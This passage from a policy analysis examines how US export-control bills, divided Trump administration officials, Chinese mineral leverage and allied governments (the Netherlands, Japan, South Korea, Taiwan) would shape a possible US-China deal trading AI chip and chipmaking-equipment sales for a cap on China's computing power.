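BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in total installed computing power, and a compute limit could help it do so. Suppose again that the United States has 10 units and China has 1, and that both double each year without a deal. Selling China half a unit cuts the American advantage from 10 times to 6.7 times. But if China accepts a ceiling of 1.5 units in return, the advantage a year later is 20 to 1.5, or about 13 times, compared with 10 times without a deal. An official could defend that certification,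 provided Congress trusted the inspectors and accepted the comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

BIS would have to deny all licences for the stronger group of chips, regardless of any certification. This group includes any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, which covers Blackwell chips. It also includes any data-centre chip first sold after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of at least 4,800, or less if its performance density was high enough. Mast wanted to stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the limits, but the rule on new chips would also block an H200-class chip designed for a compute deal, such as one that stopped working when its licence expired. BIS could revise the thresholds only with the approval of most of the agencies that review licences, and not until two years after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy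 for winning the AI race.

Mast's text would also cancel all existing licences on the day the bill became law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records Mast released in November, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but none had shipped. The approvals covered almost all the chips that CNAS thought the January rule allowed. BIS would also refuse new applications until two weeks after Congress received the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could keep the freeze short or make it last for years.

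David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China." The criticism is fair for a compute deal, since Trump could not trade Blackwells if the law forbade him to license them. But the ban could also help American negotiators a little, because Beijing would gain nothing by holding out for Blackwells if everyone knew that Trump could not supply them.

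### Other bills on chips and remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate the use of controlled chips over a network, issue licences for it and punish violations, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. It would not review licences or compel denials. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. WilmerHale's doubts about the November rule concern this power to regulate remote use. If a court found that BIS lacked it, Chinese companies might regain some of their rented computing power without Beijing conceding anything. Passing the bill would make the rule more secure, so an exemption from it would be a more valuable offer from Washington.

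Several other bills would limit what a president could promise:

| Bill | Effect on chip sales to China | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory Meeks's bill of December 2025 | Compels denial for the most advanced chips, including the H200 | No committee vote by late January 2026 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Keeps existing chip restrictions in place for 30 months | Proposed |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers first claim on chips | Passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the defence bill; dropped from the final version |

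A bill with wide support can still fail at the last stage, as the GAIN AI Act did. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) confirms that the final defense bill left it out, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, then took up the AI Overwatch Act. His Senate version would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months and forbid blanket approvals of weaker ones, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

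### The December defence bill and the new Congress

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for these restrictions to become law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in the combined bill, and that negotiators made few changes to the three measures. By December 4 neither chamber had held a final vote.

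Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the updated AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them, but Eastland gives the period as at least 18 months. If Trump signed an 18-month ban in December 2026, it would last until June 2028, leaving him about seven months in office to license a Blackwell chip. The remote-access provision could also take away a concession he can offer now, because BIS can license overseas rentals case by case.

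Trump could veto the bill, but when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. If the chip measures failed this time, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027, a week before the trade truce expires.

The next Congress will probably be less supportive of relief from the export controls. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the elections of November 3, so they will run the committees. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would normally become its chair, and his bill would ban exports of the H200 as well as Blackwell. Democrats have also promised to investigate the administration's chip approvals, which included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

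The new Democratic majorities would need 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in a full Senate to override a veto. A treaty would also need 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat supported it. But Republicans also want tighter controls. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

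A ban that Congress writes into law may take a long time to lift. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change says he regrets it because foreign manufacturers began selling satellites with no American parts. Congress didn't restore the president's power to relax those rules until January 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China.

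### Advisers who change sides

Trump's officials disagree about the controls, and some have changed position. In October 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, in opposing Blackwell sales. A year later Lutnick wanted a softer rule on rented computing power than Rubio, Greer or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did. Bessent moved the other way, from suggesting in August 2025 that the fee on chip sales be expanded to forcing the new restrictions through in November 2026.

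The disagreement became public that month when Bessent said in a television interview that the Commerce Department "has the pen", implying that Lutnick was to blame for the delay. Then, on the day BIS released the rule, Trump told reporters that one view in his administration was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do". He added, "You can't say either is wrong or right," according to the Los Angeles Times.

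BIS issued the rule in the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler, but its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule in this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*. He thought the public quarrel sent a confusing signal to businesses, allies and China.

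The quarrel matters for a chip deal because the agency that signs the licences may not be the one that negotiated the promise. Harrell raised the possibility that Trump would tell BIS to license chips despite the November rule, leaving the rule full of exceptions. Chris McGuire, who supports the controls, agreed that this could happen. But BIS could also use its discretion over licences to delay relief, particularly if officials disagree about whether China has complied.

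### The understanding Beijing says Washington broke

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule violated an "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports similar words from the Foreign Ministry. Neither ministry identified a sentence in any agreement that the rule violated.

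Trump or his officials may have privately assured Xi that they would add no major controls during the truce, as Paul Triolo suspects. Or Beijing may have taken a general promise to stabilise relations to cover chips. American officials say the controls were never part of the bargain, and the published terms of the truce contain no promise on rented computing power. Nobody outside the two governments can tell what was promised without a text, which is a good reason to write down any promise not to tighten the controls and to list the rules it covers.

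China then extended its suspension of the minerals ban a few days before the suspension was due to end. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg in the article carried by the Hindustan Times that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University was harsher, blaming the rule partly on "departmental power struggles". Both explanations let Beijing complain about the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word.

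Trump's support for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may also have reassured Beijing. Huang resigned on November 12 over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed the board. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump still believed in technology exports. But China had probably planned the minerals extension before Huang returned. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before a leadership congress in 2027.

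### How well minerals protect a promise

Beijing doesn't have to trust Washington if it can punish a broken promise severely. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US government estimates. GZERO Media describes China's retaliation in that year's trade war as effective and says that Trump backed down.

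The protection depends on Washington expecting Beijing to use it:

expected cost of breaking the promise = chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation

Suppose withdrawing chip relief would bring a president 5 units of benefit at home, and a minerals ban in response would do the United States 12 units of harm. He would keep the promise only if he thought the chance of a ban was above 5 ÷ 12, about 42%. China's mild response to the November rule may have persuaded American officials that the chance is lower than they had thought, although Zhao Minghao has warned that Beijing could still escalate.

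China also needs the threat of a minerals ban to hold the United States to other promises, such as the lower tariffs in the truce. Greer expected to finish an investigation of Chinese overcapacity by the end of 2026, which could lead to new tariffs. If China used a minerals ban to punish a late chip delivery, it could lose the lower tariffs too. The threat will also weaken as other countries find new suppliers. At a summit in Manila in November, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

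Restricting mineral exports works best for China when a president has gone back on a promise, because he can reverse his own decision. It would help much less against a law. If Congress had ordered BIS to deny Blackwell licences, Trump could not restore them without new legislation, however short of gallium American factories became, and members of Congress might be reluctant to be seen giving in to China.

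Immediate delivery would protect China better than a promise of later delivery, because neither the next president nor Congress could take back a chip already in a Chinese data centre. The 880,000 approved chips were of no use to Chinese developers until they arrived. According to Outlook India, China's own restrictions kept Nvidia from completing all its licensed H200 sales. In a deal, Beijing would therefore have to let its companies accept chips as soon as Washington released them.

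Small steps also reduce what China can lose, but they would mean repeated congressional reviews. Under Mast's text, licences that expired every three months would require four notices to Congress a year, each with new certifications and a wait of at least 30 days. BIS could avoid this by issuing one licence for the whole year and releasing each lot of chips after a satisfactory inspection. That licence would need only one approval, but its size would make it an easier target for opponents.

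A reserve of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could also protect China from an interruption in American deliveries. If China's packaging plants used 10,000 stacks a month, a first delivery of 40,000 would leave them with three months' supply after the first month, enough to keep running while a dispute in Washington held up deliveries. But the reserve would protect China just as well if it broke the limit and the United States stopped deliveries as punishment, so providing it would weaken the main American means of enforcement.

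### Whether Washington would bring the controls back

Washington might also fail to punish China for breaking the deal. Suppose China would gain 4 units by exceeding the limit and lose 6 if deliveries stopped. Inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering the violation, and Washington has a 60% chance of acting on it. China's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.6 × 6, or about 3.2, which is less than the gain of 4, so it cheats. Even perfect inspectors would raise the loss only to 3.6, so better monitoring alone wouldn't deter China.

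The Megaspeed case suggests that the US government might hesitate to impose restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The department did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until November 23, 2026, after the scandal had become public. Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed the listing to avoid escalating tensions with China. Bessent said four other parts of the government had supported the listing for months.

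As company revenue from China grew, the US would have more reason to delay cutting China off. H200 shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, so stopping them would have cost the company little. But Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. If a deal opened that market and the government still took 25% of sales, the Treasury would lose $12.5 billion a year by cutting China off. Investors could add to the pressure. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and McGuire thinks the market's volatility was probably why Trump intervened. China could also use its minerals ban as a threat. If it thought Trump already wanted to avoid a confrontation, it would find the threat more useful for escaping punishment than for enforcing American promises.

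The November rule is some evidence to the contrary, because Washington issued it days before a summit, despite the risk of retaliation and the cost to American suppliers. But overcoming the objections took a national scandal and months of pressure from Bessent, and a compute limit would need a response within weeks.

Three-month licences would help, because a president who wanted to overlook a violation would have to approve the next shipment openly. Congress could go further and forbid licences unless inspectors had certified China's compliance in the previous three months, while allowing a fixed quantity of chips if they had. China would then know what it would receive for complying, and a president could not keep approving sales after an adverse report. None of the bills before Congress contains such an exception. Congress would also have to prevent the president from choosing inspectors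 who would certify whatever he wanted, perhaps by requiring inspectors to send their reports to its committees and BIS at the same time.

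## Why equipment and memory relief needs allied consent

Even if Congress and the president agreed to sell China immersion lithography machines, the United States could not supply them, because no American company makes them. ASML in the Netherlands makes most of them, and Nikon in Japan makes others. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan. Relief on any of these goods depends partly on a government that took no part in the US-China trade talks.

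### Who has to approve each sale

| Concession | Main foreign suppliers | Allied government | US rules that also apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | Controls on restricted factories and on some machines with American technology, with exemptions for certain allies |
| Etching and deposition tools | Tokyo Electron | Japan | The same |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | A BIS licence, even for memory made in South Korea |
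| Foundry access | TSMC | Taiwan | A BIS licence for most Chinese designers' advanced chips |

For memory and foundry access, the US licensing requirement is the main obstacle, because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad. If BIS licensed a shipment of HBM, SK Hynix could probably send it unless South Korea intervened under its own law on strategic exports. In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, so TSMC would need Taiwan's permission to make a Huawei chip even with a US licence.

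For equipment, the allied licence matters more. Since 2019, the Dutch have kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2023 they extended the restrictions to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

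ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers aren't allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so. Washington can't yet offer servicing of ASML's machines as relief because China already has it.

### One machine from Washington to a Chinese factory

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants to buy an NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion lithography machines. Washington has promised to stop opposing the sale in return for a ceiling on China's AI chips.

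Washington first tells the Dutch government that it has no objection, but that message has no legal force in the Netherlands. If the factory is on BIS's restricted list, BIS may also have to issue a licence, depending on how much American technology the machine contains.

The Dutch government then decides whether to license the export. It took over this decision from the United States in September 2024, after updating its own controls, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X. Dutch officials could refuse because they feared the machine would help China's military, or delay while they asked Washington for something else, such as an exemption from new American rules.

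During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine from the Netherlands that had too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop it. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. Washington would need to persuade the Dutch in the same way to get a machine approved.

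A licence lets ASML sell the machine but doesn't require it to put the Chinese order ahead of others. ASML also keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. When the laser that provides the machine's light wears out, the replacement usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or Gigaphoton in Japan. If China broke the compute limit, the US could stop Cymer's shipments, but Gigaphoton could keep shipping unless Japan stopped it too.

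Some experts think China's advanced factories would lose the use of these tools within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the companies' engineers in China are Chinese and would stay, and the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply the light source. Parts would be a bigger problem than labour, but ChinaTalk says nobody really knows how it would turn out.

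### How China could get more machines than Washington intended

Suppose the deal allows 20 immersion machines for factories that make AI chips. The Netherlands might license another 30 for factories that say they make car chips, and Japan might license 10 from Nikon. China would then receive 60 machines, three times the agreed number, and every sale would be legal.

Chinese factories can use the same machines for both kinds of chip. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV equipment by exposing each wafer several times. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. But by one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

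An investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, found that five leading chip toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Some of the five companies are American, though supporters of tighter controls cite these figures to criticize the allies.

China can also bargain with the allies directly. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing on November 25, 2026, and the two governments issued a declaration affirming the importance of their consultations on export controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. If China could get Dutch licences by promising steady mineral supplies, it would have no reason to accept a compute limit in exchange for the same machines.

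### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave them 150 days, extendable once by up to 90. Allies would have to refuse licences for selling the listed equipment in China and for servicing tools at designated Chinese factories.

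A committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets a deadline of 240 days, which can be extended by up to 60. It replaces outright denial of sales with a presumption of denial, and it requires a licence for servicing but does not require officials to refuse it. If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's equipment. The department could claim authority over machines with any amount of controlled American content, or restrict the American parts that go into them. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would mostly be exempt, which protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants.

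The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" for allies as the best way to align the controls (U.S. Congress). It still provides for American controls if diplomacy fails. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that before imposing them, officials would have to find that diplomacy was exhausted and that more delay would materially harm American security.

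Eastland reports that the version in the pending defence bill was changed late to let ASML and other toolmakers service restricted tools in China with American permission. Earlier drafts would have banned the work. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months, which matches the House committee's 240 days. If Trump signed such a bill on December 20, the deadline would fall in mid-August 2027.

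The servicing provision would let Washington offer China a new concession, permission for repairs that need no American approval today. But relief on new machines would become much harder to grant. Suppose the Netherlands adopted matching controls and Washington then lifted its own controls on Dutch machines. If the Dutch later licensed 20 machines as part of a compute deal, US officials might have to conclude that the Netherlands had "materially weakened" its rules. The House committee's text would then give them 60 days to restore the American controls, even though Washington had asked for the sale.

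Both House versions of the act expire after five years, and a presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions, so ChinaTalk goes too far in saying the act would make American policy on chip controls "almost immutable". But five years would cover most of the period when a deal on chipmaking equipment would be most valuable to Washington.

The amuse on X newsletter objects that a fixed legal standard would also prevent useful bargains with allies. In its hypothetical example, the Netherlands offers to immediately stop servicing the best machines at several advanced factories, share intelligence and let Washington check compliance, in exchange for continued licences for older factories. A president might prefer this to broader controls that took effect later, but could accept it under the act only if it met the legal test. Supporters reply that allies will take the president's demands more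 seriously if the law requires him to act.

### What the allies have to gain and lose

China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company expects about 20% for the whole year, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. Estimates of the cost usually include only the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML earns from servicing. Tokyo Electron depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML.

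These sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese toolmakers. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the MATCH Act would also speed up China's work on competing machines. Moolenaar has the same fear but draws the opposite conclusion, telling Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and "push ASML and others out of the market". Selling new machines as part of a deal would bring ASML revenue now but might help the customers of its future competitors grow.

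The Dutch government accepts some controls but wants to decide on them itself. It has called the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Berendsen said in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the administration could choose whether to enforce the law, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

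Other European governments have supported the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), says that Europe's main security problem is Russia. European politicians also resent that Washington allows Nvidia to sell AI chips to China while trying to stop ASML from selling machines there. A deal that allowed some sales of both chips and machines would address that complaint and ease American pressure on the Netherlands.

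South Korea probably has different interests in relief on memory and relief on equipment. If SK Hynix and Samsung sold HBM to China, Chinese buyers would have less need for memory from CXMT, the two companies' Chinese competitor. If CXMT could buy better tools, it would become a stronger competitor. Seoul might therefore welcome relief on HBM and oppose relief on equipment for memory factories.

### Why agreeing to sell is easier than agreeing to stop

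Controls are harder to restore than to relax, because allies gain sales from relief and would lose them in a cutoff. A cutoff also needs more governments to cooperate. The Netherlands can supply an ASML machine without Japan's help, but a cutoff works only if every country with a comparable machine or part joins it.

In the earlier enforcement example, China would gain 4 units by breaking the limit and expect to lose about 3.2. Suppose the punishment is an end to servicing, and the Netherlands and Japan each have an 80% chance of joining in. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that both join, and China's expected loss falls to about 2.1. But one government's decision would influence the other's, so the chance that both join could be higher.

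China could also punish the allies for stopping. IO+ reports that under decrees Beijing issued in 2026, a toolmaker could face severe penalties for abandoning a Chinese contract because of another country's sanctions. Paul Triolo expects Beijing to answer any new controls with wider restrictions on rare earths and the equipment used to produce them, according to a South China Morning Post article republished in The Korea Times.

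Past decisions mostly support the claim that relief is easier to arrange than punishment. The Netherlands can be persuaded to tighten its controls, as it did in 2019, 2023 and 2024, but those steps followed long American pressure, and punishment for a violation could not wait that long. Chatham House says that Washington's changing policy on chips makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. A government that stopped its company's sales at Washington's request would worry that the United States might soon let American companies resume theirs.

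The claim is weaker for Taiwan, which restricts Huawei and SMIC under its own rules and might refuse relief that Washington wanted. It is also weaker for a government that mainly fears Chinese competitors, because such a government might object to the first sale and welcome a reason to stop selling.

### What the allies would have to agree in advance

Washington should get the allies to commit to a cutoff before anyone ships equipment, while allied companies have no new Chinese orders to lose. The agreement would have to name the permitted machines and factories, and set one total for all suppliers. Each government would report its licences to the others, so that a Nikon machine counted against the same total as one from ASML. The restrictions would also have to cover parts, software, lasers and engineers' visits, since governments can't recall a machine after delivery.

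The governments would then need a rule for deciding that China had broken the limit. If Washington could decide alone, the Netherlands would be giving up the control over its exports that it is now defending. If every government had to agree, any one of them could protect its own company by refusing. The Iran agreement's snapback offers a way to avoid both problems. Inspectors would send their report to all the governments on the same day. Thirty days after a finding of violation, every licence for sales and servicing would lapse unless most of the governments had voted to keep it. A government that wanted to avoid offending Beijing could let the licences lapse by not voting.

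Beijing would have to exempt these suspensions from its decrees on broken contracts, and each sales contract should let the supplier stop work when its licence lapses. The allies would also want help with the cost, since a cutoff that cost ASML $9 billion a year would hurt the Netherlands far more than the United States. The other governments might promise to share the losses and respond together if China withheld minerals.

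Washington would have to stop American companies' sales and servicing on the same day and promise not to extend its own controls over an ally that kept to the agreement. If the MATCH Act passes in its current form, Congress would also need to add an exception for licences that allies grant under the deal.
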